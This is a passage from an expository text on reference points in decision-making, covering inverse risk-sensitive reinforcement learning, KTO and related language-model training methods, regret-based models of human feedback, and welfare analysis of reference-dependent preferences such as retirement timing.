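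### Running the model backwards

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, infer a person's value function from their behaviour. They assume that the person has already learned, and that the observer knows the rewards and the probability of moving from each state to the next. The observer must infer how strongly the person weighs gains and losses and how much the value curve bends for each. The method therefore estimates the human model, and would need to be combined with another method to infer unknown rewards.

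The algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess the parameters of the value function.
2. Calculate the action values on which a person with those parameters would settle.
3. Convert the action values into choice probabilities with the logistic rule, and calculate how probable the observed choices are.
4. Calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the action values, and adjust the parameters to make the observed choices more probable.
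5. Repeat until the improvement is negligible.

Step 4 is difficult because an action's value depends on the values of later actions, which also change with the parameters. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that the parameters' effects on the action values obey an equation much like the one for the values themselves, so a computer can solve both by repeated updating. The algorithm can still get stuck on parameters that no small change improves, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

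The usual prospect-theory curve causes trouble here. With an exponent below 1, its slope grows without limit near the reference point, and the errors of someone with accurate expectations are often close to zero. Ratliff and Mazumdar replace it with a curve that has nearly the same shape but a finite slope at that point. For gains of size x, the new curve is

(x + ε)^a − ε^a

where ε (epsilon) is a small number. Losses get the same treatment.

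### Simulated walkers and passengers

The first test was a grid world, a board on which a simulated person moves from square to square. Most squares gave a reward of 0.1, some gave −0.1, and two squares that the person could not leave after entering gave 1 and −1. A move went in the intended direction 93 percent of the time. Simulated people with different value functions took different routes, and those who were more averse to losses kept further from danger.

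The algorithm learned from 1,000 journeys by each simulated person. Ratliff and Mazumdar measured its error by the total variation distance between the learned and true choice rules, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of rules give to any group of moves. This distance averaged between 0.010 and 0.013 with the modified curve, and between 0.015 and 0.047 with the standard curve. The learned rules also correctly predicted each person's most likely route.

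These scores measure how well the algorithm reproduces behaviour, which is easier than recovering a value function. In an earlier conference paper, *Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2017) simulated a person with a prospect-theory curve and fitted several kinds of curve to that person's journeys. On a similar measure of error, a logarithmic curve scored 0.021 and the correct kind scored 0.026. The logarithmic curve reproduced the person's behaviour slightly better on average, probably because it was easier to fit, but it overestimated the person's caution and got the most likely route wrong.

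The second test simulated passengers but used real prices and travel times for a trip across Washington, D.C., at 5 a.m. Every three minutes, a passenger either took a ride at the current price or accepted a small penalty to wait and see whether the price fell. Anyone still waiting at the end had to take the ride. The table shows the chance that a passenger took a ride immediately when the price was at its highest, 2.2 times the normal fare.

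| Passenger | True chance | Chance predicted by the learned value function |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs gains three times as heavily as losses | 18% | 18% |
| Weighs gains and losses equally | 23% | 24% |
| Weighs losses three times as heavily as gains | 41% | 41% |

Loss-averse passengers rode sooner because waiting was a gamble on the price. Ratliff and Mazumdar describe a ride as a gain if its average reward is above 0 and a loss if it is below 0. This is misleading because their model applies the value function to the temporal-difference error. A passenger who expects an expensive ride and gets one therefore has no loss, however negative the reward.

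### When a constant reference point cancels out

They set the reference point to 0 in both tests. They state in a footnote that it can be recentred there "without loss of generality", but whether that is true depends on the task.

Let y0 be a constant reference point for the temporal-difference error, so that a surprise counts as a gain only if it is larger than y0. Let u be the value function with its kink moved to 0. Once the person has finished learning, the action values satisfy

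E[u(r + g·M − Q − y0)] = 0

for every action in every state, where E is the average over what might happen next. The 0 on the right is called the acceptance level.

Suppose we know the action values that solve this equation when y0 is 0. Now change the reference point to y0 and subtract y0/(1 − g) from every action value. M falls by that amount too, since it is itself an action value. The quantity inside u therefore changes by

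−g·y0/(1 − g) + y0/(1 − g) − y0 = y0 − y0 = 0

The lowered values solve the new equation. For example, if g is 0.95 and y0 is 0.1, every action value falls by 2. The differences between action values stay the same, so the logistic rule gives the same choice probabilities.

In a task that never ends, no amount of data on a person's settled behaviour can identify a constant reference point, whatever the exponent or λ. A person who needs each step to go 0.1 better than expected will keep lowering their expectations until good and bad surprises balance again. They then act like anyone else with the same rewards and value function. The grid world never ends if a person who reaches one of the two final squares keeps collecting its reward.

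According to the footnote, the reference point and the acceptance level can "individually" be moved to zero, but moving both at once can change behaviour. For example, a person with a λ of 2, no diminishing sensitivity and a reference point of 0 might face an even chance of 0 or 10. If their acceptance level is 0, they value the gamble the same as a sure 3.33, because a loss of 3.33 counted twice balances a gain of 6.67. If their acceptance level is 5, they value it the same as a sure 5, because their expectations settle so low that neither outcome is a loss and λ has no effect. Choices can therefore reveal the gap between the kink and the level of surprise at which a person stops adjusting their expectations, and fixing both numbers at 0 assumes that there is no gap.

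### Tasks that end and reference points that vary

The cancellation also fails if the task ends at a fixed value. A finished task has no action value to lower, so a path that is certain to end after n steps loses

y0(1 − g^n)/(1 − g)

which is smaller for shorter paths. A higher reference point therefore makes a person hurry to finish. The maze robot took the longer route for the same reason when its designer added 2 to the reward for each step.

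The ride-sharing task ends when the passenger takes a ride. Suppose a completed ride leads to a state with a fixed value of 0, and a passenger who can wait only once more is equally likely to ride now or wait. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, raising the reference point y0 from 0 to 0.2 lowers the value of riding now by 0.2 and the value of waiting by 0.39. At the paper's assumed noise level, the chance of riding now rises from 50 to 68 percent. Setting the reference point to 0 therefore affects the predicted behaviour in this case, and if that setting is wrong, the algorithm may attribute the passenger's hurry to loss aversion.

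A reference point that varies by state can also change choices. For example, a courier can work in either of two districts. The northern district pays 6 per trip, but the courier is used to 5 there. The southern district pays 4, and the courier is used to 2. With any single reference point, the north is better by 2. Relative to each district's reference point, the north gives a gain of 1 and the south a gain of 2, so the courier may choose the south. The participants who preferred a good 10-cent symbol to a poor €1 symbol made the same kind of choice.

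Some reference points that vary from move to move have no effect on choices. Let φ(s) be any number attached to state s, and let the reference point for a move from s to s′ be φ(s) − g·φ(s′). Every action value in s then falls by φ(s), so the ranking of actions in that state stays the same. A constant reference point y0 is the special case in which φ equals y0/(1 − g) in every state.

### Estimating the reference point and value function together

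In *Learning prospect theory value function and reference point*, Nar, Ratliff and Sastry (2017) addressed the problem of learning both together for a person who makes a sequence of decisions. In the journal version of their paper, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019) kept the grid world, fixed the reference point and acceptance level at 0, and still listed estimating them among the open questions.

Based on the calculations above, one way to make a joint estimate is to watch the person in tasks of different lengths. Another is to assume a rule for how the reference point moves, such as the running average V, and look for effects of the past on present choices.

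Suppose a person's reference point starts at 6 and moves a fifth of the way towards each new payoff. After ten payoffs of 2, it is about 2.4. If the ten payoffs are 10 instead, it is about 9.6. The person then reads about a new choice between a sure 6 and an even chance of 3 or 9, and judges the options with the 1992 value function.

| Last ten payoffs | Reference point | Value of the sure 6 | Value of the gamble | Chance of choosing the sure 6 |
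|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 each time | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 53% |
| 10 each time | 9.6 | −6.9 | −6.6 | 42% |

The options are the same in both rows, so past payoffs must account for the difference. An observer could also estimate how fast the reference point moves by varying how many payoffs come before the choice. But the difference is only 11 percentage points when σ is 1, so measuring it well would take hundreds of choices. People's tastes can also change with experience for other reasons. For example, a person who has just earned 100 may gamble because they can now afford to lose.

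The reference point is harder to learn when the rewards are also unknown, because r and y0 appear in the equation for action values only as r − y0. Adding 1 to every reward and to the reference point therefore leaves a person's behaviour unchanged, even in a task that ends. A passenger who hurries to get a ride may have a high reference point or may receive a lower reward at every step. To separate these explanations, the observer needs another way to fix the level of the rewards, such as using tasks that pay known amounts of money.

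### Letting a neural network learn the bias

An observer could try to avoid these assumptions by having a program learn how people plan. Shah and colleagues did this with a neural network that predicted a person's moves from a map and a set of rewards. The network repeated a step similar to the Bellman equation, but training could change that step to imitate a biased planner.

A network with that much freedom could fit any behaviour even with the wrong rewards, so Shah and colleagues tried two ways to limit it. In the first, they trained the network on people's behaviour in tasks with known rewards, so that it learned how those people planned, and then used it to infer the rewards in new tasks. In the second, they knew none of the rewards, so they first trained the network to plan almost perfectly and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The second method assumes that people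 are close to rational.

They tested both methods on simulated people in grid worlds, including some who were short-sighted and some who misjudged their chances of success. The methods did only modestly better than assuming the wrong bias, because the network was only an approximate planner.

None of the simulated people had a reference point. A better network might learn one from tasks with known rewards, provided the tasks end or the reference point varies. In a continuing task with a constant reference point y0, people with different values of y0 behave identically, so no network could learn y0 from their behaviour, even with unlimited data.

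### People who are still learning

The cancellation holds for people whose expectations have settled. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies the harder case in which the person being observed is still learning. Even a constant reference point can then affect their choices.

For example, a newcomer to a town might choose between two cafés, where lunch is worth 5 at the first and 6 at the second. The newcomer initially values both at 0, tries the first, and afterwards always goes to the café with the higher value. If the reference point is 0, the first lunch is a pleasant surprise, so the first café's value rises above 0 and the newcomer never tries the second. If the reference point is 8, the first lunch is a disappointment, so the first café's value falls below 0 and the newcomer tries the second, eventually settling there.

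An observer who assumes that both people have finished learning will conclude that they have opposite tastes in lunch. An observer who models the learning can see that the first person has never tried the better café. If the observer also knows what each lunch is worth, the second person's early switch suggests a reference point above 5. Curiosity could also have caused the switch, so one switch is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the person kept switching after modest lunches and stopped after good ones.

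People can also have mistaken beliefs about the options they have tried. In the delivery example, a trip the long way could mean a penalty above 30, or a penalty of 15 with loss aversion and a reference point of 0. It could also mean that the penalty is 15 and the owner maximises expected reward but believes the chance of a drop is above 16 percent. One trip isn't enough to tell whether the cause is a strong preference, a mistaken belief or a reference point.

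A designer who infers preferences and beliefs jointly keeps all three explanations open and looks for observations that favour one of them. For example, the designer could show the owner a record of the robot's last thousand trips. If the owner then switches to the hall, they probably avoided it because of a mistaken belief. If the owner still avoids the hall, the designer still has to distinguish the effect of the penalty from that of the reference point.

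If expectations set the reference point, as they do in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, beliefs also affect how an owner judges a trip. An owner who believes the robot usually takes 7 minutes will judge a 9-minute trip differently from one who believes it usually takes 12. The designer could ask how long the owner expects the next trip to take. The answer might be inaccurate, but it would give an estimate of the reference point that doesn't depend on the choices the designer is trying to explain.

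## Reference points in models trained on human feedback

A designer can ask people what they expected. Companies that train language models usually ask people which answers they like, not what they compared those answers with, so the training method has to supply the point of comparison.

### Comparisons and thumbs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the model so that answers people like become more probable. In the usual version, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The modeller assumes that each answer has a reward and that the person follows the logistic rule, so the chance of picking answer A over answer B is

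s(reward of A − reward of B), where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

A program finds the rewards that best explain many such picks. Further training then makes high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the picks.

Comparisons between answers don't reveal where zero is on the reward scale, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged. People choose between answers with rewards of 1 and 0 just as they choose between answers with rewards of 11 and 10. But if they see one answer at a time and approve any with a reward above 5, they will reject both answers in the first pair and approve both in the second. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *KTO*, that two reward functions can predict the same comparisons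 and lead to the same best language model, yet imply that the answers differ in value to the people who read them.

A thumbs up therefore depends on a person's standard for a good answer, which they don't need when comparing two answers. Someone used to a poor chatbot may approve an answer that someone used to a good one rejects. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how companies collect feedback, Lambert adds that the form of the question also matters. Some forms let people declare a tie, while an eight-point scale used for early versions of the chatbot Claude forced them to favor one answer.

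### How Kahneman-Tversky Optimization works

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to learn from single answers labelled good or bad. It borrows the idea of a value function with a reference point from prospect theory, but the outcome it values is not money or anything else that a person receives. The outcome is the answer's implied reward,

R = log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start of training)

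An answer that has become twice as probable has an R of 0.69, and one that has become half as probable has an R of −0.69. KTO then gives each answer a value:

value of a good answer = λ_D · s(b(R − z0))

value of a bad answer = λ_U · s(b(z0 − R))

Here z0 is the reference point, b sets how steep the curve is, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights of good and bad answers. Training adjusts the model to raise the total value, which makes good answers more probable and bad ones less probable. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the logistic curve s because the power curve from prospect theory made the calculations unstable. Like the power curve, the logistic curve flattens on either side of the reference point, but it has no kink there.

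KTO's two weights share the symbol λ with loss aversion in prospect theory, but they work differently. In prospect theory, λ applies to any outcome below the reference point. In KTO, λ_U applies to any answer labelled bad and λ_D to any answer labelled good, whether its R is above or below z0. Both weights are 1 by default, so good and bad answers count equally.

In theory, z0 is the average implied reward R of the answers that the current model would write. This average is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting version. Calculating it exactly would take too long, so KTO estimates it by pairing each question in a small batch with the answer to a different question and averaging R over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, KTO sets z0 to 0. For example, if three such answers are now 4, 2 and 1 times as probable as at the start, their implied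 rewards are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so z0 is 0.69.

Because of the mismatched pairs, the model can make progress only by learning what makes an answer good for its own question. Suppose it learns to use a cheerful tone after every question because many good answers were cheerful. Cheerful answers paired with the wrong questions also become more probable, so z0 rises along with the R of the good answers, and their value hardly improves.

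### One update for a good and a bad answer

Suppose a good answer has become twice as probable since the start, a bad answer has become half as probable, and z0 is 0.69. Let b and both weights be 1. The good answer is at the reference point, so its value is s(0), or 0.50. The bad answer's value is s(0.69 + 0.69), or 0.80.

The size of each update depends on the slope of the curve, which is the weight times b times s(1 − s). The slope is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 for the good answer and 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for the bad one. With a step size of 0.1, the log probability of the good answer rises by 0.025 and that of the bad answer falls by 0.016, so the good answer becomes about 2.5 percent more probable and the bad one about 1.6 percent less probable. This calculation assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a real model, changing one answer's probability affects many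 others.

The next table repeats the calculation with other reference points.

| z0 | Value of the good answer | Change in its probability | Value of the bad answer | Change in its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | +2.2% | 0.67 | −2.2% |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | +2.5% | 0.80 | −1.6% |
| 2.08 | 0.20 | +1.6% | 0.94 | −0.6% |

The person's label determines whether training makes an answer more or less probable, and moving z0 changes only how much the model learns from that answer. In Problems 11 and 12, by contrast, moving the reference point turned gains into losses and reversed the choice.

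Answers far from z0 have almost no effect on training. If a good answer has become a thousand times less probable, the slope there is only about 0.0005. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an answer so hard to learn may be mislabeled. But it may also be correct, and KTO would then ignore it.

### Does z0 match a human reference point?

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They also trained one model, Zephyr, with several altered versions of KTO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems (GSM8K) and hard reasoning tasks (BBH).

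| Training method | Maths | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without z0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with bad answers weighted twice as heavily as good ones | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good answers weighted twice as heavily as bad ones | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Removing z0 lowered both scores by about 4 points but made almost no difference on two other tests. The reference point is therefore useful in training, but these scores count correct answers and don't measure whether people judge text against z0. Weighting bad answers twice as heavily as good ones, which is close to the average estimate of human loss aversion, cut the reasoning score by 22 points. That weighting should have helped if resemblance to people explained KTO's success.

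The data also suggest a different reference point, most obviously the rival answer. For most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues took pairs of answers and labelled the winner good and the loser bad. Whoever compared them had judged each answer against the other, so an excellent answer that narrowly lost to a better one would still count as bad.

A baseline can improve training even if it isn't based on psychology. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives one mathematically to bring training on thumbs up and down closer to DPO. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that this baseline is the average implied reward of the good and the bad answers. In the worked example it would be 0, while z0 was 0.69. Adding the baseline clearly improved the trained models, and in some tests they did better than models trained with DPO.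 On one of the same datasets, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement.

KTO's formula also works when no person judges the model's outputs. *Step-KTO* (2025) uses the same z0 for maths, with an automatic check of the final answer in place of a thumbs up. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it for code, with feedback from running the program. In these settings, a result doesn't exceed or disappoint anyone's expectations, so z0 must serve some purpose other than representing them.

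Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that people compare an answer with the other answers a model could give, and that recent examples influence them most, much as a small batch influences the reference point z0. This is a reasonable guess about people, but the program selects the answers in the batch without regard to what a particular person has just read. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that their value function is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and leave open which reference points people use.

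A direct test would be to show two groups of people the same answer, one group after poor answers and the other after excellent ones. If the first group approved it more often, the groups would probably have different reference points. KTO would give the answer the same reference point, z0, in both cases because its formula uses only the model's probabilities.

### A starting version that keeps moving

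*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) extends the analogy with prospect theory to probabilities. Language models usually improve more when they write new answers during training (online training) than when they learn from a fixed collection (offline training). The paper's explanation is that people judge a model by what they think it is likely to write, and new answers reflect this better than old ones, though people still overestimate the chance of extreme answers, as they do with gambles.

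Liu and colleagues make two changes to methods such as DPO and KTO. The first regularly replaces the starting version in the formula for R with a recent version of the model. If an answer is twice as probable as it was at the start but only 5 percent more probable than it was one step ago, its R drops from 0.69 to 0.05. The second limits the ratio of new to old probability for each word or word fragment to between 0.22 and 4.48, as a rough substitute for the way people distort probabilities.

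In instruction-following tests, win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with online training as with offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched online training, and one method ran more than six times faster than its online version. In maths, the changes let a model write new answers 64 times less often and reach the same accuracy of 59.3 percent. Most of the improvement came from updating the comparison version.

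Liu and colleagues justify these updates by saying that the standard for judging a model changes as the model improves. Similarly, the taxi drivers' reference points seemed to follow their recent earnings. But the researchers chose how often to update by seeing what trained well, not by measuring how quickly people's standards change. Updating at every step worked for instructions but made training collapse in maths, where updating every 12 to 24 steps worked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model of people comes from experiments with money and that they can't guarantee it applies to text.

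### Robots with uncertain outcomes

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) adapt KTO to stretches of robot movement that people or programs have labelled safe or unsafe. Their reference point is the average score of all the stretches in the dataset. They describe these as the stretches that people have encountered, but they again calculate the average from the robot's probabilities without asking anyone.

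Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, stay closer to prospect theory, because their outcomes have real probabilities. A simulated robot moves among pedestrians and chooses between seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated each action 50 times to see how it might turn out. They scored each outcome with these weights:

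| Feature of the outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Distance kept from pedestrians | 0.10 |
| How far pedestrians had to swerve | −0.20 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some users followed expected utility, while others followed prospect theory with either the 1992 median values or stronger distortions, including a λ of 3. One learning program assumed expected utility, and another estimated the weights and the prospect-theory parameters together. The researchers tested both programs on new scenes by measuring how much worse each program's chosen action was than the one the user would have chosen.

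Each program did best with the users it was designed for. When users followed prospect theory, the expected-utility program kept making serious mistakes even with more data, while the prospect-theory program's mistakes shrank. When users followed expected utility, the prospect-theory program's extra parameters made it perform worse. Tung and colleagues present these results as curves averaged over five runs and leave tests with real people for future work.

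Their formula subtracts a reference point r from each outcome's score, but they don't explain how they set r or give its value, even in the list of the simulated users' parameters. Whether a trip with a collision counts as a loss depends on r. A trip with one collision scores 0.20 if distance, progress and smoothness each score 1 and no pedestrian has to swerve. With r at 0, that trip is a gain, and loss aversion doesn't affect it. For a person who takes a trip without collisions (0.45) for granted, the same trip is a loss of 0.25.

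The choice of r can also change which action a user prefers. Suppose a fast action has a 10 percent chance of that collision, while a careful one goes 80 percent as far with no risk and scores 0.39. With the 1992 values and the study's decision weights, a user with r at 0 narrowly prefers the fast action, while a user with r at 0.39 prefers the careful one. If the simulated users and the program used the same r, the experiment couldn't show what happens when a program gets r wrong.

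### Summed reward and regret

A person who compares two stretches of behaviour may care about where each one leads as well as the rewards along the way. Most programs that learn from such comparisons assume that people add up the rewards within each stretch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a stretch by its regret instead, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. In a task without chance,

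regret = B(start) − [summed reward + B(end)]

where B is the highest total reward still available from a given position.

If a van is five steps from its goal and loses 1 per step, the best total it can get from there is −5. The table compares two stretches of two steps each.

| Direction | Summed reward | Best total available afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −3 | 0 |
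| Away from the goal | −2 | −7 | 4 |

A person who only adds up rewards is indifferent between the stretches, while a person who judges by regret prefers the first stretch 98 percent of the time under the logistic rule. Knox and colleagues also describe a car speeding towards a wall and another that gets scraped while avoiding a crash. The first car has the higher summed reward because it hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

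B(start) is a baseline set by the van's situation rather than by the designer's zero. Suppose the task always lasts ten steps and the designer adds 3 to the reward for each step. The summed reward for the first two steps rises by 6, which can turn a penalty into a positive reward. But the regret stays the same, because B(end) rises by 24 and B(start) rises by 30, the sum of the other two increases.

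If the van can end the task by reaching its goal, adding 2 to the reward for each step makes it better to keep driving, much as the same change sent the maze robot on the longer route. This changes regret but not the difference in summed reward between two stretches of equal length, so a program that assumes people compare sums can't determine which version of the task they have in mind. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to identify the best behaviour, while comparisons based on summed reward sometimes aren't.

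Regret uses the best available behaviour as its reference point, so when chance plays no part, every stretch of behaviour is either a loss or exactly at that point. Two people in the same position with the same rewards have the same reference point, whatever they expected or were used to. When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares the average result of each action with that of the best action. Buying a lottery ticket with a poor average payoff therefore counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

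To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons. They scored each model by its prediction error, so lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57, which means the typical probability given to the person's actual answer was 50, 54 and 57 percent. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

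The result also doesn't establish that people use B(start) as a reference point. When two stretches begin in the same place, B(start) is the same for both and cancels out. A person who adds the rewards so far to the best total still available would then give the same answers as a person who feels regret. Stretches with different starting points could distinguish the two, but Knox and colleagues' statistical test combined the start and end values into one number.

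### Changing the question

A designer can choose a preference model first and then try to get people to give answers that fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this in the delivery game. They showed people each path's summed reward or regret, trained people to calculate one of them, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They replaced it with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to think about summed reward, and with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to think about regret.

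| Change | People per group | Answers fit summed reward better? | Answers fit regret better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Too small a change to be sure |

People given no special training or question already tended to answer according to regret, which left less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. In a version of the game with random tunnels, they asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the rewards along a path and where it ended. The clearest effect was an unintended shift towards regret.

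This approach can help when the human model is wrong. The researchers had taught everyone the same rewards, so they could check whether a program learned the right ones from people's answers. In most of the experiments, answers that fitted the intended model better also produced better learned rewards. Training people to use summed reward was an exception. Their answers fitted the model much better, but the program learned worse rewards from them, because comparisons of sums can leave the best behaviour undetermined.

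The experiments also show that a designer can easily influence the answers by changing the question, even when the paths and rewards stay the same. The deaths also stayed the same in the disease problem, but there "save" and "die" described one result in two ways. The questions about outcomes and decisions ask about different things. Someone can say, without contradiction, that the car speeding towards the wall has the better immediate outcome and that the other driver made the better decision. It would be a mistake to record either answer as the person's overall preference.

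That mistake is harder to catch in a language model, where nobody knows the true rewards. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form opinions, especially about values, only when asked. When they removed the least consistent raters from a set of judgements about harm, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of the questions. Inconsistency can have many causes besides framing, so they recommend asking the same question in equivalent wordings and checking whether the answers agree.

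A designer could also word the question so that it states the reference point. Instead of asking only for a thumbs up or down, the designer could ask whether an answer was better than the person expected, better than the previous answer, or good enough to use. The same answer might get a yes to one question and a no to another, but the designer would know what the person had compared it with. The designer would still have to decide which of these standards the model should learn to meet.

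## Whether a reference-dependent judgement is part of what a person wants

Suppose an employee who earns $50,000 expects a 10 percent raise and gets 5 percent. The employee's reference point is the expected $5,000, so the $2,500 raise feels like a $2,500 loss. Even if a program that schedules the employee's hours has correctly learned this reference point, its designer still has to decide whether to count the felt loss as part of what the employee wants or leave it out as a mistake.

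Most research on reference points doesn't address this question. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018), a survey of the field, uses "preferences" for models that predict what people do, "and not what people would like to do". A model can predict every choice the employee makes without showing which ones are good for them.

### Overtime after a disappointing raise

Suppose the employee can work overtime for $25 an hour. The cost of one more hour, in tiredness and lost free time, rises steadily from $10 at the start to $25 after 50 hours and $40 after 100. Each dollar of income has a consumption utility of 1, and each dollar short of the expected raise subtracts another 1. For simplicity, income above the expected level brings no extra pleasure.

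While the employee is short of $5,000, an hour's pay is worth $50, because it adds $25 of income and removes $25 of felt loss. The employee therefore works 100 hours, which makes up the missing $2,500. Without the felt loss, the employee would stop after 50 hours. The second 50 hours bring in $1,250 but cost the equivalent of $1,625.

The table shows how two changes would affect the employee's welfare.

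| Change | If only consumption utility counts | If the felt loss counts too |
|---|---|---|
| The program limits overtime to 50 hours | Gain of $375 | Loss of $875 |
| The manager says in advance that the raise will be 5 percent | Gain of $375 | Gain of $375 |

The limit spares the employee 50 hours of work that aren't worth the pay, but leaves a shortfall of $1,250. Whether the limit helps depends on whether that shortfall counts. The advance warning helps either way, because the employee stops after 50 hours and doesn't feel a shortfall.

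### Real feelings or mistakes

The argument for counting the felt loss is that disappointment is a real experience and that how a person's life feels is part of how well it goes. If both premises are true, a program that ignores the employee's disappointment makes the same kind of error as one that ignores tiredness.

The first premise is empirical, and the evidence is mixed. *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (Reck and Seibold, 2023) cites a 2006 study by Kermer and colleagues which found that people avoid losses because they wrongly predict how much losses will hurt. It also cites later work, including brain-imaging studies, which suggests that the pain is real. But even real pain can be smaller than the person's choices imply. In the example, the overtime limit would help the employee if each dollar of shortfall actually hurt by less than 30 cents' worth, even though the employee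 acts as if it hurt by a full dollar.

A $2,500 raise buys the same things whatever the employee expected, but this doesn't show that the felt loss is a mistake. Even if choices should depend only on what they change in a person's life, disappointment is one of the things that happen in a person's life. To conclude that the employee has no good reason to work the second 50 hours, one must also assume that disappointment doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute.

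A better argument would be that people themselves reject these judgements when they think them through. This sometimes happens. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem with two simultaneous decisions, most people chose a worse combination of gambles, but everyone who saw the gambles combined chose the better one. The employee, however, may still feel let down even after fully understanding that the money is the same.

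### How the best policy differs

Reck and Seibold leave this question open and calculate what follows from each answer. They write a person's welfare as consumption utility plus a weight times gain-loss utility, where the weight is 1 if felt losses count and 0 if they are a bias.

Reck and Seibold apply this to retirement in Germany, where official letters present the Normal Retirement Age as the normal time to stop work. Workers born in 1946 were about thirty times as likely to retire in the month they reached that age, 65, as expected from the surrounding pattern. The pension rules gave them a financial reason not to stop exactly then, so money doesn't explain this. Reck and Seibold conclude that people treat work beyond the normal age as a loss of free time. They estimate the felt loss from an extra month of work at about 46 percent of a month's wage.

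They then simulated two reforms that would each delay retirement by an average of 4.5 months. One raises the normal retirement age from 65 to 66. The other raises the pension bonus for each year of work past the normal age from 6 percent to 10.44 percent. The table shows the total effect per worker, including the effect on the pension system's finances.

| Reform | If only consumption utility counts | If felt losses count too |
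|---|---|---|
| Raise the normal age to 66 | +€7,638 | +€8,749 |
| Raise the bonus to 10.44 percent | +€8,219 | −€523 |

If felt losses are a bias, people retire too early, and a larger bonus for working longer and a higher normal retirement age both correct this. If felt losses count, the larger bonus makes them bigger by paying people to work further past the age they consider normal. The best bonus is 20.4 percent a year on the first view and 7.8 percent on the second. A higher normal age helps on both views because people then expect less free time, so they feel a smaller loss when they work longer.

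Reck and Seibold prove a more general version of this result. In most of the models they consider, changing a reference point moves welfare in the same direction whether or not welfare includes felt losses. The proof assumes no diminishing sensitivity, so it doesn't cover the full prospect-theory curve.

The result would conveniently avoid the philosophical question, but it has an awkward consequence in the simplest model: because lowering a reference point never does harm, a government should keep raising the normal retirement age. Reck and Seibold point out that people may also compare their income with what they would have earned by working until the normal age. With this comparison included, the benefit of raising the age to 66 falls to €2,713 if felt losses count, and an age much above 66 would be too high. Workers can also lose out even when the total benefit rises. In the simpler model,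 if the government cuts pensions for people who retire before the new normal age, as such reforms usually do, the average worker is worse off whether or not felt losses count.

### Choices that survive a change of frame

Some economists try to judge welfare without deciding which feelings count. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties, and prefers to define welfare in terms of choice. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel propose, roughly, that one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

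Suppose the employee works 50 hours of overtime after a letter that describes the raise as "5 percent more than last year", and 100 hours after a letter that describes it as "half of what we planned". After either letter, the employee would choose 50 hours over none and 100 over 150. By Bernheim and Rangel's test, 50 hours is therefore better than none and 100 is better than 150, but the test can't rank 50 against 100. Reck and Seibold explain in slides from 2025 that an option passes this test in their model only if it is better whether or not felt losses count. The manager's advance warning passes, but the limit on overtime doesn't.

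Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein tried to infer more from the same data. They treat each choice as a response to a set of options and a frame, meaning a feature of the situation that affects the choice but not the person's interests. They then ask which underlying preference could have produced all the choices, given a theory of how frames distort them. A modeller with evidence that the second letter makes people exaggerate a shortfall would give more weight to the choice of 50 hours. But if the theory of distortion is wrong, the inferred preference may be wrong too.

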